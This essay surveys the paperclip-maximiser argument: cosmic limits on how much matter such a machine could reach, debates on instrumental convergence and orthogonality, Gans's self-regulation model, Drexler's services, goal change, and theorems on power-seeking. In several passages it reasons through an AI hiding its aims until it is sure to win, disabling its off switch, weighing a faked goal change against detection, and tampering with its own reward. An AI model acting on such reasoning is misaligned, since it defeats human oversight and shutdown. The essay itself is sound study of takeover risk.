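The expansion of space between groups of galaxies is speeding up, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unknown form of energy present throughout space. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explained why this limits how far anyone could travel. In the long run, distances between groups will double every 12 billion years. On a map of where every galaxy is today, a ray of light crosses 8.65 billion light years in its first 12 billion years. By then the remaining gaps are twice as wide, so in the next 12 billion years the light crosses only 4.33 billion, and after that 2.16 billion. The total approaches 17.3 billion light years but never passes it.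 The actual limit is 16.5 billion, because space is currently expanding at a slightly higher rate than this simple model assumes.

The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts this boundary at a redshift of about 1.8, in agreement with Ord. Redshift measures how much the universe's expansion has stretched a galaxy's light, and most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deep images have redshifts above 1.8. People can see them as they were long ago, but nothing sent from Earth will ever reach them.

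A probe that maintains a constant fraction of light speed can reach that fraction of the distance light can. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a probe at a tenth of light speed can reach only a thousandth of the matter. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes do worse than this rule suggests because they coast, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows them. Armstrong and Sandberg also counted only bright galaxies. For both reasons, their total at 99 per cent of light speed is 4 billion galaxies rather than nearly 20 billion.

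The reachable region shrinks by about three galaxies a year, which is only one part in five billion. According to Ord, waiting a million years before setting out would put 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, waiting 100 million years 2 per cent, and waiting a billion years 20 per cent. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would still be reachable, because gravity holds them together.

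All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, and there is now some reason to doubt it. Berkeley Lab (2025) reported that a model in which dark energy changes over time fits the combined data better than the standard model does. The data came from a three-dimensional map of galaxies, made with an instrument called DESI, and from studies of supernovae, radiation left over from the early universe, and how gravity bends light. According to Symmetry's *New DESI results strengthen hints that dark energy may evolve*, the combined results show signs that dark energy's effect may be weakening. UKRI, in *DESI completes 3D map of the Universe and continues exploring*, still describes this as a hint from DESI's first three years of data.

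The limit could remain even if dark energy were weaker. Ord expects roughly the same results as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped permanently, a probe could in principle visit any number of galaxies, although most of the matter might decay before it arrived. *Limits to Value* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) makes the stronger claim that the reachable universe is finite under the various cosmologies physicists have suggested.

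### From matter to paperclips

Ord's figures allow a rough count of one-gram steel paperclips. The reachable region contains about 10⁵³ kg of mass and energy. Dark energy makes up 69 per cent of that, which leaves 31 per cent as matter. About 98 per cent of the matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be impossible to collect. The other 2 per cent is ordinary matter in more convenient places, mostly stars. Nearly all of it is hydrogen and helium. Suppose that one part in a thousand by mass is iron, which is roughly the proportion in the Sun, and treat steel as pure iron. Then the available iron is

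10⁵³ kg × 0.31 × 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 6 × 10⁴⁷ kg,

or enough for about 6 × 10⁵⁰ paperclips.

This assumes that the machine travels at almost the speed of light, can take stars apart, wastes nothing, and uses no iron for its own equipment. With Armstrong and Sandberg's coasting probes, the total falls to about 3 × 10⁵⁰ at 99 per cent of light speed and 9 × 10⁴⁸ at 50 per cent. Fusing light elements into iron releases energy, as happens in heavy stars, so given enough time the machine might also turn much of the hydrogen and helium into iron, raising the total by a factor of up to a thousand.

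Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴ kg and is about one-third iron, enough for 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips. The rest of the reachable universe could supply roughly 3 × 10²³ times as many. Nearly all the material a paperclip maximiser could use is therefore beyond Earth, though for people the disaster would be complete once Earth was lost.

### When patience pays

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered whether a prize of that size calls for haste, measuring it in human lives. The local supercluster contains some 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settlement. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would therefore appear to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

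Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, that avoiding permanent failure matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can influence last for years or decades, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas never settling space loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The argument requires that each additional life counts as much as the one before, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived, although Bostrom thought both conditions could be loosened a little.

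A paperclip maximiser meets both conditions if it values every paperclip equally, no matter when the paperclip exists. If it has a 50 per cent chance of success by moving against humanity now and a 51 per cent chance by waiting, then waiting raises its expected number of paperclips by 2 per cent. By Ord's figures, a delay would have to last about 100 million years to lose that much. Such a machine has a strong reason to behave well until it is almost certain to win, unless waiting itself lowers its chances, for instance because somebody might build a rival.

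If the machine discounts the future, valuing a paperclip made next year 1 per cent less than one made now, the same improvement from 50 to 51 per cent is worth a delay of only two years. Discounting also makes trips to other galaxies not worthwhile. With a yearly discount *r*, a paperclip made *t* years from now is worth (1 − *r*)ᵗ of one made today. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away. Even at a discount of 0.01 per cent a year, the value of a paperclip made there shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁹ by the time a probe arrives. If all 6 × 10⁵⁰ paperclips in the reachable universe appeared at the moment of arrival, they would be worth far less than one paperclip today. The trip stops being worth even one paperclip today once the discount reaches about 0.005 per cent a year.

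Discounting matters much less for short trips. The nearest star is just over four light years away, so a probe at half the speed of light would get there in less than nine years, and at a 1 per cent annual discount the paperclips it made would keep more than 90 per cent of their value. The next star is not much farther on, so the same calculation applies. A machine with a modest discount would therefore spread from star to star through the Milky Way and stop only at the wide gaps between galaxies. Discounting would also give it a reason to start converting the Earth sooner.

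A machine's goal could also have diminishing returns, as money seems to have for people. Bostrom remarked that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. Suppose that a machine already has the Earth's 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips and can gamble them on getting the whole reachable universe, but will be left with one paperclip if it fails. The risk might come from its own probes, since Ord points out that the aims of distant settlements could drift away from the original purpose, and a probe that stopped pursuing paperclips could become a rival. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which the machine would accept the gamble, for three ways of scoring *n* paperclips.

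| Score for *n* paperclips | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| *n* | About 1 in 3 × 10²³ |
| log *n* | 54% |
| *n*/(*n* + 10²⁴) | 99.95% |

The first machine would gamble on expansion at almost any odds. The second machine's score is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in paperclips adds the same amount, and the universe is worth less than twice as much as the Earth. The third machine's score can never exceed 1, and the Earth alone brings it to 0.9995, so even a small risk would stop it from expanding. With no risk or other downside, all three would expand, for the same reason that Bostrom's machine with 32 paperclips kept checking them. The third machine would still use most of the Earth's iron, so its limit would have to be far lower before people were any safer.

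### What an empty sky may mean

If an optimiser from Earth could reach other galaxies, one from another galaxy could already have reached ours. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached the Milky Way by now. They found about 2.6 million if the probes left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed. Yet astronomers have found no sign of any such visitor. In the University of Oxford's *Silence in the sky*, Sandberg suggested that intelligent life may be very rare, be hiding, or die out easily.

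If civilisations regularly built machines that destroyed them and then expanded, one of those machines should have reached us, and it would be at least as noticeable as an expanding civilisation of living beings. The silence may therefore be evidence against the paperclip argument, but its strength depends on how many civilisations arose early enough and near enough to reach us, which nobody knows. Suppose there were *k* of them, each with a chance *q* of producing an expanding optimiser. The chance that none did is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With *k* = 100 and *q* = 5 per cent, that is 0.6 per cent, and the silence would be strong evidence that *q* is lower. With *k* = 1 and the same *q*, it is 95 per cent, and the silence would be hardly any evidence at all.

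Expanders may also be hard to see. Ord showed that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would be halfway to Earth before its light first reached us. At nearly the speed of light, it would arrive almost as soon as it became visible. A civilisation could hide entirely by delaying conspicuous work until the light from that work could no longer reach outsiders in time. This would suit a machine whose goal doesn't depend on when the paperclips are made, provided that the stars it leaves shining in the meantime waste only a small part of the usable energy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that the evidence counts against conspicuous galaxy-wide civilisations but does not rule out quiet expansion by machines, and recommends searching for artefacts and faint traces of technology.

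Anyone who can look up at an empty sky must live somewhere that no expander has yet taken. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues built a model on this fact to explain why humans have appeared so early in the life of the universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) calls a civilisation loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies. If loud civilisations eventually fill most of space, they set a deadline for species like ours, which can arise only where loud civilisations have not yet arrived. On this view, every young civilisation sees an empty sky, so seeing one does not guarantee that expanders are rare everywhere.

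In the model, each loud civilisation starts at some point in space and time, spreads in all directions, and stops where it meets another. An optimiser from Earth would therefore meet its neighbours long before it reached Ord's limit. If it met them on all sides at a tenth of that distance, or 1.65 billion light years, it would get a thousandth of the volume, enough for about 6 × 10⁴⁷ paperclips.

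An optimiser would also lose more territory by delaying if it had neighbours. When two civilisations approach each other at nearly the speed of light, each year that one of them delays its start moves their eventual border half a light year towards it. A million-year delay would lose the optimiser about 0.09 per cent of its territory, compared with 0.02 per cent lost to cosmic expansion in an otherwise empty universe. Neither loss would matter much to a machine that values every paperclip equally, and even a thousandth of the reachable universe would give it 3 × 10²⁰ times as many paperclips as the Earth would.

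## 2016–2021: objections from intelligence, competition and engineering

A paperclip maximiser would threaten the iron in 20 billion galaxies only if somebody built it and it kept its goal. Between 2016 and 2021, a psychologist, an economist, several philosophers and some leading AI researchers gave reasons to doubt that this would happen. Some thought nobody would build such a machine, and others thought it would hold itself back or end up with a different goal.

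### Would a clever machine miss the point?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker included AI "that will turn us into raw materials" in a list of doomsday fears that he thought had grown out of hand. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that a machine brilliant enough to rearrange matter would not wreck the world through an elementary misunderstanding of what people wanted, because understanding what people mean is part of being intelligent. On this view, a caretaker who set fire to a school hall because the headteacher told him to get everyone out by noon would be showing a lack of intelligence, rather than great intelligence and an unusual goal.

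Pinker also suspected that stories of AI takeover come from human psychology. *Existential risk from AI*, an online overview, quotes the complaint that these stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador similarly argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do.

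Their article started an online argument with Stuart Russell, whose textbook had described Minsky's machine. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the argument. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the probability that the human switches it off is *p*, the robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − *p* by leaving the button alone and with certainty by pressing it. Pressing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero. The robot would press the button without having a survival instinct or a wish to dominate, and without misunderstanding its owner's request for coffee.

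Zador objected that a real robot would risk retaliation if it attacked people. If other people would stop the robot with probability *r* after it pressed the button, pressing is better only when *r* is less than *p*. A robot with a one in a thousand chance of being unplugged would be foolish to start a fight that it loses half the time. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador was right that violence is often a poor plan, but under his alternative the robot still has a reason to prevent a shutdown.

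LeCun also argued that the robot no longer has a reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. He said that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and only incompetent ones would leave themselves no way to correct it. He compared building such a machine to building a car without brakes. Even a superintelligence, he argued, would be physically vulnerable, as people are to viruses. He also claimed that a second machine designed solely to stop it would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

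Russell answered that sensible people already give powerful systems the wrong objective, and gave the example of social media recommendation systems that had maximised clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped doing this years before. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had stopped only after finding that the objective was wrong. The example also supports LeCun, since Facebook did correct the objective. But the coffee robot has a reason to resist correction, so successful repairs to systems that could not resist, such as Facebook's, are weak evidence about it.

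Russell wanted designers to stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their trying to do so suggests that it is doing something wrong. It also has a reason to leave alone parts of the world whose value it is uncertain about. A paperclip maximiser has no such uncertainty, so Russell's approach works only if designers build the uncertainty in from the start.

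Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the two sides might differ mainly over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objectives right, but Russell did not. Bengio understood Russell to fear that armed guard machines could also have bad objectives. Bengio himself also worried that one person, through stupidity or greed for power, might release a dangerous AI.

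Some of LeCun's remarks now look outdated. He compared the debate to arguing about the sex of angels, saying that nobody had even the beginnings of a design for autonomous systems with much intelligence. Companies now sell AI systems that write software and operate a computer by themselves. Specialised programs still win at chess, but general language models have overtaken many specialist text programs. Pinker's point has held up better, because these models usually understand loosely worded requests. That makes a catastrophe caused by misunderstanding alone less likely, but it does not reduce the risk of one caused by a system learning the wrong goal.

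### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made a more careful version of the objection. They took the standard argument to have two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They thought both premises were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid.

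Müller and Cannon argued that "intelligence" means general intelligence in the premise about control, the kind humans have but more of it, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. The argument would work if one meaning fit both premises, so they tried each in turn.

Müller and Cannon argued that general intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life, and stop. They saw no reason why a machine with more of the same ability could not do the same.

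Instrumental intelligence avoids that difficulty but may be too narrow to threaten anybody. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it takes in no information from outside the game. To become dangerous, it would have to recognise, for example, that its opponent accepts bribes or that somebody might unplug it. Müller and Cannon compared a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that could take over the world would have to work out what the problem is, as the general does.

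Müller and Cannon then imagined a vastly improved program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, it can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently cannot work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon found this limit arbitrary. They asked why a machine that can recognise that bank robbery is relevant to Go would never recognise that the value of Go is open to question.

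The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the machine can consider all of these thoughts. Considering a claim is different from accepting it, and greater intelligence makes people less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether it is bad to kill all humans depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false, other things being equal. If it means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world", the machine may well accept the claim and carry on, because it does not care about that balance.

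Häggström also drew on Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument about goal preservation, which philosophers later attacked over its timing. The argument is that a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would judge the change by how many paperclips it would produce, so it would almost always keep its original goal. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why so intelligent a machine could not recognise a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that the final goal of a machine that did so must have been to make paperclips until something better turned up, rather than simply to make paperclips.

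Häggström admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. They might not be if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them must act on them. He called this combination of three disputed philosophical claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Even the Tall Order might not save anyone. If the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine would replace people with whatever matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for humans in this case and using the rest of the accessible universe to maximise pleasure. Müller and Cannon accepted that a superintelligence might judge human extinction to be for the best, but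 thought it odd to call that outcome a risk.

Häggström thought the Tall Order unlikely, and pointed out that uncertainty about it reduces the danger without removing it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a 20 per cent chance of being true should then put the overall chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent.

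Häggström has the stronger argument on the main point. An ability to reason about ethics does not by itself create a motive to be ethical, and Müller and Cannon offered no mechanism that would. Their comparison with humans is harder to dismiss, because people do revise their deepest goals. Häggström attributed this to confusion about what they want, but a machine might be confused in the same way, especially if nobody had written its goal down. Persuasion could then change its goals, though it might make them worse as easily as better.

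Müller and Cannon still thought that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they accepted that their own argument might contain a mistake.

### A paperclip maximiser with its own control problem

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Gans accepted that a machine could be highly intelligent and want only paperclips, but argued that it might still choose not to become powerful. Digitopoly's blog post announcing the result, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), described it as preliminary. The journal *AI & Society* published Gans's paper in 2026.

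Most economic models assume that people trade because both sides gain. Gans instead used a "jungle" model, in which a stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one owns. He ranked all humans by strength *s*, from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest), and wrote *f*(*s*) for the resources held by people at strength *s*. In this model, an AI that is stronger than every human and can always use more resources takes everything.

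A new AI would not begin in that position. It would start with a strength of zero and have to spend resources to gain more. If reaching strength *y* uses up *c*(*y*), the AI chooses the *y* that maximises

∫₀ʸ *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*),

which is the total it can take from everyone weaker than *y*, less what it spent on becoming that strong. It will take everything if, at every level, the resources of the next person up are worth more than the extra strength needed to seize them.

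Suppose that everybody owns the same amount, that the total is 1, and that *c*(*y*) = *ky*²/2. If *k* is 0.5, each further step always gains the AI more than it uses up, so the AI robs everyone and has 0.75 left. If *k* is 2, further steps stop being worthwhile at *y* = 0.5, so the AI takes half of all resources, uses half of that on the effort, and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone. The AI must also carry out each step with resources it already has, so it needs to get its first resources without using any, perhaps by persuading somebody to hand them over.

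Up to this point, the model supports the paperclip argument whenever gaining strength takes few enough resources. Gans then added two assumptions. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, much as a firm hires specialists. The second is that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it.

These assumptions give the paperclip maximiser the same problem that humans have. The specialist would want power rather than paperclips, and it would soon be stronger than the maximiser. It would take the maximiser's resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. A maximiser clever enough to foresee this would never switch the specialist on. It can safely use an AI that specialises in research, because it can withhold resources from an assistant that has no power. The research AI will not create a power specialist either, for the same reason.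 None of these AIs can seize anything, so they have to trade for what they need, and Gans concluded that they could not leave humans worse off.

The reassuring result in Gans's *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018) depends on the maximiser being unable to make a loyal specialist AI. Gans considered a specialist whose goal is to fetch resources for the paperclip maker and then stop. He argued that it could never be completely sure that it had finished or that nobody would need it again. Since being switched off might be irreversible, it would stay on and keep gathering power, like Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. But Gans could not rule out an AI that improves as a single system and keeps its goal as it does so. He says the result may fail if an AI can "just do it", or if it can solve the control problem "with perfect confidence".

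A paperclip maximiser would not need to be certain that the specialist would stay loyal. In Gans's model, the specialist is certain to return nothing. Suppose instead that it has a small chance of staying loyal, and that a loyal specialist would win the whole reachable universe. A machine that values every paperclip equally would give up all the paperclips it could make from the Earth for a chance as small as about 1 in 3 × 10²³. It would do better to wait until it had improved those odds, since it would lose very little by a long delay. Gans's argument is therefore a reason to expect such a machine to be cautious and wait, but not to hold back permanently. The argument works better for a machine with a limited goal, which has less to gain from the gamble.

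Current practice fits Gans's assumptions in one respect. Developers often train new AI models from scratch, so a model that helped build its successor could not assume the successor would share its goals. But humans face the same control problem and are building more powerful AI anyway, so the problem deters only a builder that notices it and is not in too much of a hurry.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, a paper for the legal publication *Lawfare*, Salib also argues that self-improvement is less likely than most accounts assume. He says regulators should concentrate harder on the other dangers of AI.

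*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a different economic remedy, a market mechanism in which all the agents state how much each possible action is worth to them and the mechanism chooses the action with the highest total. As paperclips pile up, the maximiser gains less from making more and everyone else gains more from stopping it, so at some point the mechanism chooses to stop production. This assumes that an extra paperclip becomes less valuable to the maximiser, or at least that the maximiser cannot outbid everyone else. It also assumes that the maximiser obeys the market, which the strongest agent in Gans's jungle does not need to do.

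### Services instead of agents

One engineering objection is that there may be no reason to build a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI will arrive as a growing range of services, each of which performs some task for people. A translation service, one of his examples, could become far better than any human translator and know a great deal about the world, but its task would end once it had translated the document.

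One of these services would be the development of new services. AI research could then speed itself up, as Good had predicted, but without a single machine that rewrites itself and pursues its own plans. Developers would use separate tools to propose designs, test them and look for faults, and people would decide what to build. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could. Drexler argued that a collection of services need not behave like one agent with one goal, and that rival systems could check one another's work. On this view, step 1 of the paperclip argument fails because general agents "offer no compelling value", a phrase from one of his chapter titles.

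The reply is that customers pay for results, and supervising a service takes up their time. Suppose moving a company's accounts to a new program takes 300 steps and the bookkeeper needs a minute to approve each one, so she spends five hours on approvals. An agent that asks her only about the ten doubtful steps takes ten minutes of her time, and most companies would rather buy that. They would have the same reason to let the agent handle the remaining ten steps alone, particularly once it makes fewer mistakes than she does.

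Since 2019, companies have built and sold general-purpose agents that take an instruction in ordinary language, plan the steps and carry them out on a computer. Drexler's doubts about the demand for general agents now look mistaken, though he did count agents as one kind of product among others. His view that most useful tasks are limited has held up better. An agent that repairs a piece of software in an afternoon and then stops is still providing a bounded service. But the technology also allows a customer to tell an agent to run a business as profitably as possible, a task with no such end.

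Drexler warned that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build and could strengthen people with bad intentions, and he did not present his proposal as a guarantee of safety. But he expected strongly self-modifying agents to appear, if at all, in a world that already had superintelligent services. People would then have powerful tools for dealing with them, unlike in Bostrom's 2003 scenario, where the first superintelligence might have no rival. This prediction remains untested because the agents on sale today do not rewrite themselves in this way.

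### Goals that change

A machine that could edit itself might find an easier way to succeed than making paperclips. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, illustrated this with a sliding puzzle, in which a program must put eight numbered tiles in order on a three-by-three grid. After *n* moves, the program scores 100 − *n* if the tiles are in order and −*n* if they are not. In his example it can finish in two moves, for a score of 98. Menezes then let the program use a move to rewrite its own scoring rule so that every position scores infinity. No other move can lead to a higher score, so the program makes the change and stops moving tiles.

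He argued that every superintelligence built by human designers would end up like this, because it could defeat any safeguard they put around its scoring rule. Stronger safeguards would make things worse by keeping the machine active for longer. During that time it might start a process of artificial evolution, whose products would compete to survive as living things do.

The rewriting earns an infinite score only if the program mistakenly uses the new rule to decide whether to adopt it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain that a rational agent changes its goal only if it expects the change to serve its *current* goal better. By the puzzle program's original rule, spending one move on the rewriting and leaving the tiles out of order scores −1, while solving the puzzle scores 98.

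Menezes's prediction could still hold for a machine with a mislearned goal. Training might produce a machine whose goal is a high score for its own sake, and such a machine would tamper with the rule. But tampering would not necessarily make it harmless. If its score has a maximum and its goal is to stay there for as long as possible, it will need electricity and spare parts, and it will have a reason to stop people from resetting it. Only a machine whose goal did not depend on how long the high score lasted, or that could reach an infinite score, would have nothing left to do.

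Miller and colleagues found a more convincing reason for a goal to change. Omohundro had already suggested that an agent might adopt a real desire for revenge and reveal it to deter an enemy. Miller and colleagues extended the idea to bargaining in general. In their story, programmers discover that their paperclip maximiser has improved itself to about human level, and they consider switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it was strong enough to ignore them. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. Later it includes the rest of humanity, because outsiders might also switch it off, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check the change. Because its goal has changed, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it becomes powerful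 enough to do so.

A machine may do better by sincerely changing its goal than by pretending to, because other agents can see at least part of the goal and treat the machine accordingly. Suppose the programmers give it a 10 per cent chance of survival if it keeps its goal and a 90 per cent chance if they believe it has changed, and that a sincere change means using half of its future resources for people. Judged by the old goal, keeping that goal is worth 0.1 of what the machine could make with all its resources, and a sincere change is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the programmers shut down any machine they catch pretending, pretending is worth 0.9 times the chance of not being caught. A sincere change is therefore the best choice only if they would catch a pretence more than half the time.

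A bargain of this kind would benefit people, but it requires knowing the machine's real goal, which developers cannot yet determine reliably. It also has to happen while people can still threaten the machine or offer it something. Miller and colleagues agreed that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to bargain and would keep whatever goal it had.

A bargain would not always improve a machine's goal, either. In a later example from Häggström, a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about them too. The stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise, if it obeys. The maximiser obeys because that leads to more paperclips. A captor with worse aims could make the same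 threat. The machine in Miller and colleagues' story prepares for such threats by giving itself an overwhelming aversion to yielding to blackmail and making sure potential blackmailers know about it.

The story ends among thousands of equally powerful machines from other civilisations, competing for the same resources. Any machine that keeps its original goal falls behind those with goals better suited to making allies and deterring enemies, so the survivors end up with nearly the same goals. The paperclip maximiser now devotes only a small share of its attention to paperclips, but the resources it still uses on them could have given trillions of people long and happy lives.

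## 2015–2023: what the theorems on power-seeking prove

Between 2015 and 2023, a handful of researchers tried to replace examples such as Russell's coffee robot and Omohundro's chess robot with proofs. A critic can always answer an example with another one, as Zador did with his force field. The researchers defined agents, goals and resources precisely enough to count how many goals give an agent a reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about whether real machines resemble the agents in the proofs.

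### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. Each region is in one of a finite number of states, and at every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions need resources and some produce them. A resource can be energy or matter, but also a technology, because owning a machine makes new actions possible. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the plan with the highest total.

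Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that every state of that region gets the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that the agent would often take resources from the region anyway. They called a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them, and also produces new ones. If those new resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes taking resources from the region the agent does not care about.

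Even an agent that cares a little about the region may take its resources. Suppose the agent can score at most 100 elsewhere without those resources, and the state of the region can change the score by at most 5. If the resources would raise the score elsewhere to 110, every optimal plan takes them. If they would raise it only to 103, the theorem does not apply and the agent might leave the region alone.

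The paper's main example is a universe in which each region is a row of cells containing 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can permanently destroy a cell by burning it, which yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a cell. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and like it that way, while the agent cares only about another region, which reads 0000. The agent burns all four of the people's cells and uses the energy to change its own region to 1111. An agent that cared about both regions would still spoil the people's pattern, because it would flip nearly every 0 to a 1 or burn it for energy.

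Such an agent trades with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the result, *New paper* (2015), stressed this prediction. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also answered the suggestion that a powerful AI would ignore humanity because space has so many resources. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and has around 100 million joules stored in living things. However much energy was available elsewhere, the agent would leave this energy behind only if collecting it used up more than it yielded.

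The theorem is weaker than the example suggests. It guarantees only at least one action that produces resources in the neglected region, and a single solar panel in the Sahara would satisfy it. The agent burns everything in the example because every cell is fuel and burning it carries no risk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their theorems were neither difficult nor meant to be surprising. Their agent effectively knows the result of every action. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death or self-preservation only crudely.

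### States, rewards and patience

Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, looked for what most goals have in common in a given environment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. A state is a complete description of the situation, such as the position of every piece on a chessboard and whose turn it is. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible next state.

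A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects each time it is in that state. In this model, the reward function is the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total.

The discount rate *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much an agent values future rewards, and an agent with a higher *γ* is more patient. A reward of 1 is worth *γ* if it comes one step later and *γ*² if it comes two steps later. An agent that collects 1 at every step forever gets rewards worth 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *γ*). That is 2 when *γ* is 0.5 and 100 when *γ* is 0.99.

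### Power as a number

Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it with the formula

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) · E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) is the highest discounted total reward that the agent can earn starting from state *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. This leaves the best total from the next step onwards. If every later reward were 1, that total would be *γ* + *γ*² + …, or *γ*/(1 − *γ*), so multiplying by (1 − *γ*)/*γ* converts the total into an average reward per step, in which earlier steps count for more. E is the average over reward functions, weighted by their probability.

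POWER is therefore how well an agent could expect to do from a given state if it did not yet know its goal. For example, a sixteen-year-old raises her POWER by choosing the school subjects that keep the most careers open.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, so the POWER of that state is the average of one draw, which is 1/2. If a hall leads to three rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them forever, it will pick the room with the highest reward. The highest of three draws averages 3/4, so the hall has a POWER of 3/4.

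The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal under consideration is to shut down, no state has more POWER than shutdown. The formula also assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy, however unlikely it is to do so. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so anyone who can buy a ticket has the power to win by this measure. Turner and colleagues pointed this out and proposed a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

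### Two doors

An agent choosing between two doors illustrates how the theorems work. One door leads to shutdown and the other to a hall with three rooms. The agent is so patient that only its final state matters. If the rewards for shutdown and the three rooms are drawn independently from the same distribution, each of these four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the hall door is best three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would be best 99 times in 100.

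A less patient agent has less reason to choose the hall, because going through it means reaching a room one step later. If the rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that the hall door is best is 1/2 + *γ*/4. That is 75 per cent for a perfectly patient agent, 72.5 per cent when *γ* is 0.9, and 50 per cent for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

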